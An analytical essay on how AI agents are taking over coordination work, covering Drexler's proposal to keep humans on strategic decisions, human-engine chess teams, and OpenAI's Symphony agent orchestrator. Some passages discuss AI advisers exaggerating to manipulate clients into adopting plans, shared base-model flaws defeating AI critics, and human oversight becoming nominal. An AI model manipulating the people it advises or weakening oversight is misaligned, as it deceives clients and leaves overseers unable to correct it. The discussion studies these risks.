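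The example is persuasive, but it depends largely on the law. A drug company gains little by skipping an ethics review if the regulator then rejects its drug. No regulator requires a person to approve the plan for a report on heat pumps, so that approval has to be worth the delay it causes. Drexler does argue that oversight has economic value in engineering design, because finding out what people want is part of designing the product. A firm that skips this step may save time but build the wrong product. This argument supports keeping the client involved in setting the goal more than it supports keeping the coordinator who manages the work afterwards.

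### The case for keeping strategic decisions

Drexler partly agrees with Gwern's argument that faster AI agents will displace people. Where AI makes better decisions, judged on both speed and quality, competition will push people to let it decide. The pressure is greatest for tactical decisions, those about immediate action when delay can do harm. Drexler's examples include steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles and high-frequency trading.

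*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger chooses the destination, but the taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it may have to avoid an accident without time to ask anyone.

Strategic decisions guide action over a longer period. They have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Drexler therefore thinks quality matters more than speed in making them. A strategy made slowly can still include very fast responses. For example, the United States planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for a rapid counterstrike.

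The argument rests largely on the claim that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A person can look at several plans, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, and choose one. The firm still benefits from the AI's reasoning and loses only the time the person takes to choose.

In an emergency, Drexler says, a decision maker could scan the menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice". People could also approve in advance a strategy that gives the AI a lot of freedom in extraordinary circumstances. Drexler thinks events will rarely require an entirely new strategy faster than a person could choose one, especially if people had excellent advice when they made the old strategy.

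Finally, Drexler expects senior decision makers to want to keep their authority. Each further decision they hand over brings less benefit and adds risk, because the AI may not share their preferences. He expects them to hold on "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps after losing the trust of more powerful people. That exception is a large one in business, where a board can replace a chief executive who wants to stay in charge, and investors can put their money into a competitor if the board won't act.

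### Whether slower decisions lose contests

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo predicts strong pressure to remove people for efficiency. He imagines a company where one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out. If the chief executive can't improve on the work of either, there is no reason to keep the executive. The AI systems could then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

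Shah considered an extension of this argument, in which companies with AI chief executives outcompete the others until every company has one, but he didn't think it mattered much. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, and the person would only check that its plan made sense, much as a driver follows Google Maps but watches for closed roads. Shah weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped solve problems like cancer and global poverty.

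The time a person takes to decide matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. Drexler expects strategies to guide long periods of work, but faster AI could shorten those periods. If a firm takes two days to choose a strategy and its agents take eight days to carry it out, a competitor that lets AI choose instantly is 25% faster.

However, the firm's agents can continue with the old strategy during the two days it takes someone to choose a new one. If a tenth of that work turns out to be useless, the firm loses 0.2 days per cycle. With eight-day cycles, the competitor's advantage falls from 25% to 2.5%. This is probably the best defence of Drexler's position, and it works as long as the new strategy resembles the old one. When conditions change so much that all the work done in the meantime is useless, the firm loses the full two days.

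A small advantage also matters more in some contests than in others. A company selling heat-pump reports can survive being 2.5% slower if its reports are better, but an army may not get a chance to make up for a lost battle. McCluskey considers military AI an especially risky case because the goals are hard to specify and the incentive to get ahead is strong. Drexler counts fast military exchanges as tactical and says people can still set the strategy. But if a war could end within hours, people might have little time to make strategic decisions once it had started.

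### How many choices people would have to make

Drexler treats strategic decisions as fairly rare, but they may become more frequent as AI produces more work. Suppose one heat-pump report in 20 raises a question, such as what to do about countries that offer loans, and a person needs 30 minutes to settle it. In an eight-hour day, that person can settle 16 questions, enough for 320 reports. A firm producing 3,200 reports a day would need ten people to answer questions, even if AI did all the other coordination.

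People can answer some questions once and for all. If nine in ten questions repeat an earlier one, the 3,200 reports raise only 16 new questions, which one person can handle. Drexler similarly suggests that AI services could consult people when unsure whether they would approve, and learn from the answers across many uses. The person's workload then depends on how often new kinds of question arise. That workload could grow much more slowly than the number of reports, although new questions are most common in open-ended work.

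The arrangement also leaves the AI to judge whether a question is new. It may treat Italian tax credits like Polish loans because both replaced a grant, although a person would have wanted to handle them differently. Nobody would see the mistake unless they checked some of the cases the AI had settled alone.

A firm could also keep its human workload constant by raising the threshold for what counts as strategic. An executive who once chose the countries for a report might later choose only which kinds of reports to sell. People would still make every decision the firm calls strategic, but far fewer of the decisions it used to call strategic.

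### Who writes the menu

A person who chooses between four plans depends on whoever selected them. Drexler discusses part of this problem in a chapter on advice. An adviser that tries to produce good results has a reason to persuade the client to take its advice, and may exaggerate to do so. Drexler proposes judging advice by the results it would have if the client accepted it.

For example, suppose plan A would earn a client $100,000 and plan B $120,000. If the AI describes the plans honestly, the client has a 50% chance of adopting either one. Plan A is easier to oversell, and exaggeration raises its chance to 90%. If the AI's score is the plan's value multiplied by the chance of adoption, overselling plan A scores $90,000 and describing plan B honestly scores only $60,000. If the score is the plan's value once adopted, plan B scores $120,000 and plan A $100,000, and the AI can't raise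 either score by exaggerating.

This removes one incentive to manipulate the client, but it can be hard to apply. A developer may have to estimate the value of plans from the results of clients who followed earlier advice. A system could make those results look better by discouraging clients with difficult problems, so the developer would have to correct for differences between clients who accepted the advice and those who didn't.

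The scoring rule also doesn't determine which plans the person sees. Drexler suggests offering plans that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is at least as good in every respect and better in one. There may be hundreds of these. One plan could produce a cheap report that covers few countries, while another costs more and covers loans as well. If the AI shows four of 200 such plans, it has rejected 196 that some client might have preferred. The person keeps more control by adding options, asking why the AI left others out, or getting plans from a different system, all of which take time.

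Competition could worsen the advice people rely on even if it never forces them to give up strategic decisions. Drexler acknowledges that when developers compete for users, the most popular adviser may be one that gives appealing but harmful advice, just as false news can attract the most readers.

Drexler hopes that other AI systems will examine plans and warn people about flaws. But in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett points out that most important AI systems now descend from one of a few base models. Problems in a base model may carry over to its descendants. If the planner and its critic share a base model, they may miss the same flaw.

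A quick choice from a good set of plans can still give a person some control. People know things about their own preferences that the AI may not, such as how much risk they will accept to finish early, and they can express these in a minute. Checking whether the AI has estimated the risk correctly takes longer. A quick choice hardly affects the result when the plans are about equally good, and it gives little protection when one is much worse in a way its description doesn't reveal.

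Ngo thinks that someone who only checks an AI's plans is not meaningfully in the loop. He compares the AI to a chief executive and the people to a board of directors. A board has power over the executive, including the power to dismiss them, but it may not know when to use that power if it learns about the company mainly from the executive.

### Whether separate services can keep up

Drexler's proposal also requires that a collection of services be able to compete with a single, more integrated system. Shah doubts that it can. In deep learning, systems trained on a whole task have often outperformed systems that people built from separate parts, as in computer vision and language. Shah expects services to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them gradually, task by task.

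When services are separate, human coordinators can inspect what one passes to another. If separate services research and write the Polish chapter, a person can read the research before the writing starts. An integrated system might have no such stopping point. As a compromise, a reader of Shah's summary suggested keeping the services separate but training them together. Shah replied that this would probably make the information they shared harder for people to interpret.

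Drexler answered Shah by email that the advantage of integrated agents is an illusion. He argued that they seem simpler because their mechanisms are hidden, and that a system doing a complicated job must still divide the work internally. Drexler is right about the need for internal structure, but Shah's objection still holds, because a structure that training discovers may work better than one people can follow.

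Ngo adds that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his criticism, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on much of his background knowledge and revise the impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would share this work. He objects to making people specify or even understand what each part of an AI system does, which he expects to be very uncompetitive, but he doesn't object to the system having parts.

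Ngo also doubts that a service could coordinate others on unfamiliar tasks and remain bounded. It would need broad knowledge of the world, and it might have to carry out and monitor plans from start to finish. He guesses that Drexler would build this overseer from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well it could compete. Barnett's comparison of jobs supports Ngo. A translation system can use less computing power by being narrow, but a chief executive benefits from being extremely general. If coordination is more like the executive's job, specialisation will help least in the role that Drexler wants to divide.

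### Drexler's later position

Looking back in 2023, Drexler thought his general model fitted the way people were using AI, although he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to particular tasks. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex than services. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that someone would build them. He didn't revisit the chapter on strategic decisions.

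In later work, Drexler proposes "open agencies" for important tasks, in which people provide guidance and AI systems plan and implement the work. AI therefore does most of the task decomposition, while people continue to direct and develop the systems. Drexler contrasts this with a dominant agent whose goals people may have only one chance to set. A critic of *The Open Agency Model* replied that people may also have only one chance to deploy an agency if it is generally intelligent, and that developers can also limit a single agent's time and money. The critic wanted an analysis of how reliably human gatekeepers would prevent accidents.

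Drexler acknowledges in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that competition limits people's choices in the near term, but he expects AI to create many new options. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he still argues that people can steer very capable AI through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. Neither claim shows that a firm using such a workflow would keep up with a firm that had removed people from its workflow.

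### What Gwern and Drexler predict

Both arguments imply that AI will take over dispatch, integration and most of decomposition. Gwern's also implies that AI will go on to set goals and judge results, except where something like regulation prevents it, because a person who does only these things will eventually cause most of the remaining delay. If Gwern is right, firms that keep people in those positions would probably lose ground, and the people who remain would probably end up approving almost everything the AI proposes.

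Drexler predicts that AI will take over the fast and bounded parts of the coordinator's role, while people keep choosing between strategies without making their firms uncompetitive. If he is right, we should see people sometimes reject the plan the AI would have chosen, and their firms should do at least as well as firms that let the AI decide.

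## Advanced chess: people who combined the advice of several engines

In the 1990s, chess programs, called engines, became good enough to help even the best players. People have competed with the help of engines ever since, sometimes against engines playing alone. The results show fairly directly what a human coordinator added and how long that advantage lasted.

In June 1998, the year after he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a new form of the game that he called advanced chess. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The six-game match ended in a 3–3 tie. With only one engine each, the players had little to coordinate. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, leaves open whether player and engine came to depend on each other or the player still decided alone.

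Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle chess tournaments, in which an entrant could use any number of people, computers and engines. Most games gave each side 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. An entrant could also let an engine play by itself, so the results allowed a comparison between teams with a human coordinator and engines without one.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

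Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first Freestyle tournament using three home computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, the level of ordinary club players. In the final, they beat a grandmaster, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5. Four days before their win, with four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported the earlier elimination of two Hydra machines, which had special chess hardware and up to 32 processors.

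In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) say they usually began with three or fewer possible moves, which came from their own experience or from the engines' consensus. Each of them explored different lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, so they had some idea of when to trust it. They divided up the work, assigned it and made the final judgments, while the engines did most of the calculation.

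They had also prepared. In the decisive third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the server, and at move 16 they played an idea from a recent correspondence game. By then they had more time on their clock than at the start. At move 23, nearly every engine recommended a pawn move, but they played a queen move because it interfered with their opponent's only sensible plan.

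The result became a standard example of what people and machines can do together. Players called such a team a centaur, and in 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, borrowed the term to speak of "centaur warfighting". *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of how to combine human and machine decisions, notes that centaurs consistently finished first in the freestyle tournaments, although engines were already stronger than any human. It also cites an argument that skill at configuring the machine matters more than skill at chess.

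One short match is weak evidence for that. Stephen and Cramton admit that their position in one game of an earlier round was probably lost, and by mid-2007 their team was only 33rd in the freestyle ratings. But luck doesn't explain everything, since Cramton qualified for the final again in 2008 under a different name, as ChessBase reported.

### When engines playing alone caught up

Gwern puts the turning point at around 2007, when games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including misclicks, that the opposing engine could exploit, but the tournament records support only part of this account.

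Engines did well on their own as early as April 2006, when a faster time limit of 45 minutes plus five seconds per move left people less time to contribute. Four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. According to Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the engine Rybka came third by itself, one place behind a team of Rybka and its author, Vasik Rajlich. The organisers then returned to 60 minutes to give people a more useful role. In the next tournament, Nickel counted three unassisted copies of Rybka in the tie-breaks for the final, and none reached it.

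By June 2007, about half of the 112 Freestyle entrants were letting their engines play automatically. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that Rybka, running on 32 processors and entered as Mission Control, won the qualifying event. Five of the ten finalists had qualified as engine-only players, although one of these had human help for the last few games.

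In the final, however, teams with people in them took the first four places, and Mission Control came sixth. It played six such teams, drawing with five and losing to one (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In the game it lost, Nick Carlin's team chose a sharp opening and played a fairly new move that was missing from the engine's opening book, its stored list of prepared replies. The engine kept moving quickly when it needed to search for longer. Carlin's team then began an attack whose point lay further ahead than the engine had searched, and the game was lost by the time its search reached that point.

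People could still beat the strongest engine in 2007, but some of them were hardly involved. Dennis Breder helped to choose moves in only two of his nine games and still tied for second, which Nickel attributes partly to a strong opening book. Breder also benefited when an opponent ran out of time in a drawish position, the kind of error Gwern describes. Mission Control, an engine playing alone, had done badly in the previous final because of endgame bugs and lost connections.

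Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, measured the human advantage from the moves themselves. They had an engine grade the moves in three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008 and in games between leading engines of the same period, and then converted the errors into ratings. The freestyle players came out at 3106 and the engines at 2985. On the standard rating scale, the weaker side's expected score is

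1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. A difference of 121 points gives the engines about 33% and the freestyle players 67%. If the comparison stops at move 60, because engines playing alone tend to have much longer games, the difference falls to 56 points and the freestyle players' expected score to 58%.

People may not deserve credit for all of that. The engines in the comparison had one processor core each, while many freestyle entrants used four or eight processors, and some of the finalists were themselves engines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which covers all eight tournaments and uses a different engine as the judge, reports that freestyle players chose the judge's preferred move more often than engines did, but that their errors were slightly larger.

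By late 2013, engines playing alone were rated 3083, about the same as the freestyle finalists of five years earlier. Regan and colleagues conclude that the human advantage had gone. But they compared new engines with old teams, because nobody had held a comparable freestyle tournament since 2008. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that a team led by Anson Williams, who had also won in 2007, finished first of 30 when such a tournament was held in 2014. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine called Zor won and the best centaur came third.

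Gwern's date is therefore about right for when an unassisted engine could keep up with most human teams, but several years too early for the best teams, who kept winning until at least 2014.

Preparing openings was the job that lasted longest, as Gwern also says. Mission Control's operator cited better opening preparation as one reason it improved in 2007. People do this work before the clock starts, so it doesn't slow the engine down. Drexler's idea of guidance from outside the main loop is similar.

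### Correspondence chess, with days for every move

In correspondence chess, players send each other moves and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Slowness is almost no disadvantage in this format, so any remaining human advantage in judgement ought to be visible.

It has become very hard to see. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of every world championship final up to the 32nd:

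| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 59% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The fall at the end is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd final. Of the other 120 games, 116 (97%) were draws. Some of his losses may have had little to do with chess, since a contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of them through an engine, which rated the final positions as even.

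Jon Edwards won that championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Edwards (2023) says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

The 33rd ICCF World Championship final ran from 2022 to 2025. In November 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) reported 55 draws and no wins. Aleksandr Dronov, one of the 17 finalists, then died, and a month after that count there were nine wins. Ten players eventually shared the title, and they may have finished ahead of the rest only because they still had unfinished games against Dronov when he died.

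The variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces at the start, which makes most opening preparation useless, but it hasn't made players easy to rank. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) records that a seven-player final ended in June 2026 after almost four years and needed an additional tie-break that favours the lower-rated player.

In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards attributes the draws between these players to an enormous amount of human time, rather than to the engines alone. He calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw with them by running the engine Stockfish on a laptop. He describes positions in which an engine rated a sacrifice as good only after he had made it examine the consequences.

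The draw rate shows that the finalists are about equally strong, but not whether they add anything to their engines. It would be the same if none of them added anything or if all of them added the same amount. To find out which is true, the ICCF would have to let some unassisted engines into a final and see whether they lost.

Past championships suggest that skill mattered until fairly recently. Dronov won three finals between 2007 and 2018, which would be surprising if the results were mostly chance, though having better computers may have helped him. ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* shows that he won the third title with three wins and 13 draws, only half a point ahead of the next two players.

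Edwards himself thinks he has few ways left to win. A few years ago he could still win by finding in advance a move whose value lay beyond the engines' search. Now, he writes, the main hope may be to manoeuvre for a long time in positions where the pawns are locked. He tried this in the 32nd final and spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step in his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed plans, but the game was still drawn.

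The economic half of Gwern's argument is mostly about delay. Correspondence players can take all the time they want, so delay doesn't explain why their advantage has shrunk until it is barely measurable. If an engine's first few suggestions are all good enough to draw, choosing carefully between them doesn't change the result.

### Why chess is a favourable case for machines

Developers of chess engines have advantages that are rare in other fields. The rules and the goal never change, and every finished game has a definite result, so a developer can play two versions of an engine against each other thousands of times and keep the better one. An engine can also score any move in seconds. The score may be wrong, as Mission Control's was, but a deeper search will often correct it.

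The rules of chess define winning, so a chess coordinator may have to decide whether to risk a loss to play for a win but doesn't have to set the goal. The coordinator of the heat-pump report does, for example when deciding whether the report should cover loans. The decline of the centaur is therefore good evidence about decomposition, dispatch and judging when the output is checkable, but weak evidence about open-ended work, where setting the goal is part of the job.

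Chess also limits how much a better coordinator can help, because a game in which neither side makes serious mistakes is a draw. A report can usually still be improved, so good human judgement might go on making a difference for longer than in chess.

Even under these favourable conditions, the change was slow. Seventeen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a team led by a person could still win a freestyle tournament. The change could be faster or slower in other fields, where it will also be harder to tell when the human advantage has gone. A firm that sells reports, for example, has no tournament in which its coordinators compete against unassisted AI, so it could keep them after they have stopped helping or remove them while they still help.

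## OpenAI's Symphony: replacing the engineer who assigned work to agents

OpenAI has reported what happened when some of its engineers stopped assigning work to coding agents and let a system called Symphony do it. Software companies, too, don't hold tournaments between human coordinators and unassisted AI. Software is harder to check than a chess result but easier to check than the heat-pump report, because automated tests can show whether a program meets its specification but not whether the specification describes the right program.

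### Three to five sessions per engineer

In late 2025, a team at OpenAI decided to build an internal tool without any human-written code, so Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. According to *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), each engineer opened a few Codex sessions, gave each one a task, checked the output, corrected the agent and repeated. Most could comfortably manage three to five sessions at once. With more, they got less done, because they forgot which session was doing what and had to keep intervening when agents stalled.

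That range includes the 4.75 agents from the span formula, but the match is partly luck because the heat-pump example used invented timings. The formula is more useful for estimating how long agents run alone. If an engineer can keep three to five agents busy, each agent must run alone for two to four times as long as the engineer spends on it. An agent that needs 5 minutes of attention would run alone for only 10 to 20 minutes.

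Other people who run several agents report similar or lower limits. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive, told an Irish Times columnist that he runs no more than two or three agents at once, though he had heard people say engineers should use ten. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, repeats the programmer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel wears a person out by 11 a.m. Danjou is overwhelmed by noon on days with fifteen agents, and admits to approving sales emails without really reading them when there are too many to follow.

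Usage records are consistent with these anecdotes. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In that time, 84% of users never ran more than two sessions at once, and only 4.7% reached four or more. Even the heavier users spent over 80% of their active time with a single session running. People may have been able to run more sessions than they did, and the records omit any agents that a session started by itself. According to Tessl, Jellyfish also found that highly experienced engineers tend to reach their limit at four agents.

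A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers found a similar ceiling, although it counted AI tools rather than agents. Fortune (2026) reports that workers felt more productive with up to three tools and much less productive with four or more. Workers who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

But the limit depends on the work. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues had assigned small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. Such tasks need little attention, so one person can run many of them. OpenAI tried to make this possible for larger tasks by automating the parts of coordination that took up the engineers' attention.

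### A task board and a loop

Software teams usually track their work on a task board. Each ticket describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and has a status such as "Todo", "In Progress" or "Review". OpenAI's engineers connected Symphony to a commercial board called Linear and made the board the record of where all the work stood. They no longer had to open a session for each task, because Symphony made sure that an agent was working on each ticket they wrote.

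The part of Symphony that does this is an ordinary program with no AI in it. It repeats a short loop, by default every 30 seconds:

1. It checks the agents that are already running. It stops any agent whose ticket someone has closed or set aside, and any that has shown no activity for five minutes.
2. It fetches the open tickets from the board.
3. It sorts them by priority, and then by age.
4. It starts an agent on each ticket that is ready, until it reaches a limit, which is ten agents by default.

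If an agent crashes or stalls, the program restarts it after a delay of 10 seconds, which doubles with each further failure up to five minutes. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators lost the most time when they failed to notice that a drone needed them. With its default settings, Symphony first restarts a silent agent in less than six minutes, whether or not anyone has noticed the silence.

Each ticket has its own workspace, a separate folder where its agent works. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's files, which was one of the problems in Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organised teams. The program also starts tickets in the order their dependencies require. OpenAI's engineers wanted to upgrade React, a library for building web pages, but first had to move the project to a build tool called Vite. They marked the upgrade as blocked by the move, and no agent started on the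 upgrade until the move was complete.

When an agent finishes, it usually hands its work to a person for review. According to OpenAI, the agent attaches material including test results, comments from earlier reviews, an analysis of the change's complexity and a video of the new feature in use. If the reviewer accepts the change, the agent merges it into the shared code. It may first have to resolve conflicts with other changes or rerun unreliable tests, which engineers used to do.

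Symphony doesn't require human review. Its specification mentions review only as one example of where an agent's run may end, and lets each team choose its own approval rules. A team could remove the reviewer by editing the text file that describes its workflow.

### From dividing the work to approving a plan

For a large project, an engineer can file a ticket that asks for a plan instead of code. An agent studies the existing program and the company's internal messages and documents, and proposes how to do the work. Once the engineers are happy with the plan, the agent breaks it into a tree of smaller tickets and records the dependencies between them. The loop then starts every ticket that isn't blocked.

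So the agent also does most of the decomposition. The engineers still control it, but they do so by approving one plan rather than dividing all the work themselves. This is close to Drexler's idea of a person choosing from a menu of options, except that the agent may offer only one plan unless the engineers ask for alternatives.

An agent that notices a performance problem outside its task can also file a ticket about it, and a person later decides whether and when to schedule the work. Product managers and designers can file requests without knowing how to run a coding session.

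| Part of the role | Before Symphony | With Symphony |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Engineers | Engineers, product managers and designers, with suggestions from agents |
| Decomposition | Engineers | Agents, after people approve a plan |
| Dispatch | Engineers | A program |
| Integration | Engineers guide each change until it is merged | Mostly agents |
| Judging the result | Engineers | People, using evidence that agents prepare |

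At first, OpenAI's engineers used Codex agents only to implement the task on each ticket, as one fixed step in a sequence. But the agents could also split a task into several changes and respond to reviewers' comments, so the fixed steps limited what they could do. The engineers gave them more tools and began to assign them objectives, as Kotliarskyi and colleagues say a good manager would. The agents could then do jobs that the original steps didn't cover, such as closing old proposals or reporting how much work the team had completed and abandoned.

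Giving agents only an objective is practical because a team that prescribes each step has to rewrite its instructions whenever a better model can do more. But setting only an objective also leaves people fewer natural points to inspect the work before it is finished.

### Six times as many merged changes

Programmers propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which others can review before they merge it. In the first three weeks with Symphony, some teams at OpenAI merged six times as many pull requests as before.

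By the earlier formula for removing a step, no longer having to steer agents could explain a rise this large if steering had taken up five sixths of the engineers' time. An engineer who had spent 50 minutes of every hour steering agents and 10 minutes reviewing their work could merge six times as many changes by only reviewing. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of its engineers' time that would confirm it.

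OpenAI had no control group, so improvements in Codex or a backlog of easy tickets could have caused part of the reported rise. "Some teams" may mean the teams that gained the most, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the gain lasted.

Merged changes also differ in size and value. If an agent splits one large change into three small ones, the count triples while the amount of work stays the same. Suppose the new changes were on average half as large as the old ones and a fifth of them were not worth having. The sixfold rise would then be a 2.4-fold rise in useful work (6 × 0.5 × 0.8), which would still be a large gain. Kotliarskyi and colleagues call pull requests "a means to an end" and consider it more important that engineers now try ideas they would once have thought too expensive. They say a failed attempt costs OpenAI close to nothing, but a company that pays for its tokens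 may have to be more selective.

Other companies may also find it harder to get the same results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* points out that Symphony works best in a codebase that already has automated tests, safeguards and a structure that agents can follow. OpenAI had spent months building these before it built Symphony. OpenAI calls Symphony a preview for trusted environments and doesn't plan to maintain it as a product.

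Many developers were still interested in Symphony. Over 15,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project by April 23, 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck, so it built a system* mentions versions that others adapted, including one for Claude Code. But the bookmarks and adaptations don't show whether anyone outside OpenAI merged six times as many changes.

### What the engineers gave up

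When engineers ran the sessions themselves, they could correct an agent while it worked. With Symphony they lost most of that ability, and some agents returned work that "completely missed the mark". The engineers usually responded by adding tests, instructions and documentation so that the next attempt would succeed, rather than repairing the work by hand. They also gave agents a way to try out the finished app in a browser.

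Like the retries in the earlier calculation, this depends on recognising failures with little effort, and it works less well when the agent needs a decision that nobody made in advance. Suppose the Polish chapter of the heat-pump report were a Symphony ticket, and the agent discovered that Poland now offers loans. Teams can pass such questions to a person. But in the specification's example for trusted environments, a request for human input ends the attempt as a failure, so an agent under that rule would have to guess.

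OpenAI's engineers therefore still use interactive sessions instead of Symphony for ambiguous problems and for work that requires strong judgement or expertise, which they usually find the most interesting. Symphony does most of the routine work, so they can concentrate on one hard problem at a time. In April 2026, people still closely directed the open-ended work at OpenAI, even though it had perhaps the best conditions of any company for automatic coordination.

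Developers elsewhere are making similar changes. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and then analysed discussions among developers on Reddit. Developers reduced the work of supervising agents by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervision and turning advice they often repeated into reusable files. But they still had to work to understand what their agents had done. That could become harder if, as at OpenAI, they no longer watch the agents work.

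### Who notices that two pieces don't fit

The strongest case for keeping a human coordinator in software is that agents can build programs that don't work together. Suppose one agent builds an address book in which each customer has a single address, while another builds a delivery system that lets customers have several. Both programs pass their own tests, and the problem appears only when someone combines them. Thoughtful Technologist's essay *Humans Aren’t the Bottleneck*, which predates OpenAI's post, argues that this is a greater danger than delay. A person who understands all the work can stop the agents before they build on incompatible assumptions.

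The essay divides coordination into three layers. The mechanical layer includes passing information between agents and detecting when two agents are changing the same thing. The judgement layer includes deciding which agent's assumption should give way, which may depend on what customers need. The accountability layer covers who answers for the result. Much of Symphony automates the mechanical layer, as the essay recommends. The essay and OpenAI differ over planning, because OpenAI lets an agent work out how the parts of a project depend on each other.

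The problem is common. Of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' experiment, 14 had previously had agents make overlapping or conflicting edits. One developer they interviewed found that reconciling such edits took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Symphony's separate workspaces stop agents from interfering with each other's files, but they also hide each agent's assumptions from the others until someone merges the work.

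Software can find some of these conflicts in advance. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding tools that were better at finding dependencies had a 14% better pass rate and finished 2.1 times as fast. A planning agent could probably notice that the address book and the delivery system use the same customer records, but it may not be able to tell from the code whether customers should have several addresses.

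The essay also cites Google, which removed its managers in 2002 and brought them back within months. This is good evidence that large projects need coordinators. It is weak evidence that the coordinators must be people, because Google couldn't have tried AI coordinators then.

Symphony's human reviewers are less able to catch such problems than the essay's ideal coordinator. They approve the overall plan, but after that they mostly see finished tickets one at a time. If an assumption is missing from both the plan and the tests, a reviewer can catch the problem only by remembering a related change from another ticket, and there are now six times as many changes to remember. OpenAI hasn't published how often its agents produced incompatible work, so it's hard to tell how serious this problem is.

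### Review as the next bottleneck

Once engineers stop steering agents, review takes up most of the time they still spend on each change. The engineer in the earlier example, who needed 50 minutes to steer a change and 10 to review it, could complete 8 changes in an eight-hour day. Without the steering, the same engineer could complete up to 48, or 96 by spending only 5 minutes on each review.

Rejected changes make the limit lower. Tessl reports that people merge about 80% of the pull requests that humans write but only about 60% of those that AI generates. If every review takes 10 minutes, each merged change costs a reviewer 12.5 minutes when humans write the code and 16.7 when AI does. (The developers who tested Long and colleagues' planner and dashboard avoided this cost, because they didn't have to review or merge anything.)

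At Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, one of the Claude Code agents had a role similar to Symphony's but somewhat larger. It kept the list of active work, wrote instructions for other agents, integrated their results and merged the changes. In late September 2026, the company began to enforce a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, reports that the median time from opening a pull request to merging it then rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours.

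Meanwhile, the number of merges rose from 45 to 129 a week. Manji, the company's technical lead, doesn't attribute either change to the rule, because the company also changed its testing and merging and cleared a backlog in the same period. But the figures show that latency and throughput can rise together. Agents can start new tasks while finished ones wait for a reviewer, so slow reviews don't necessarily reduce output until the reviewers have no time left.

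Review was also partly automatic. One engineer had agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and made the decision. Both engineers thought review mattered most when they compared a change with something outside it, such as real data; simply rereading the code added little. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed.

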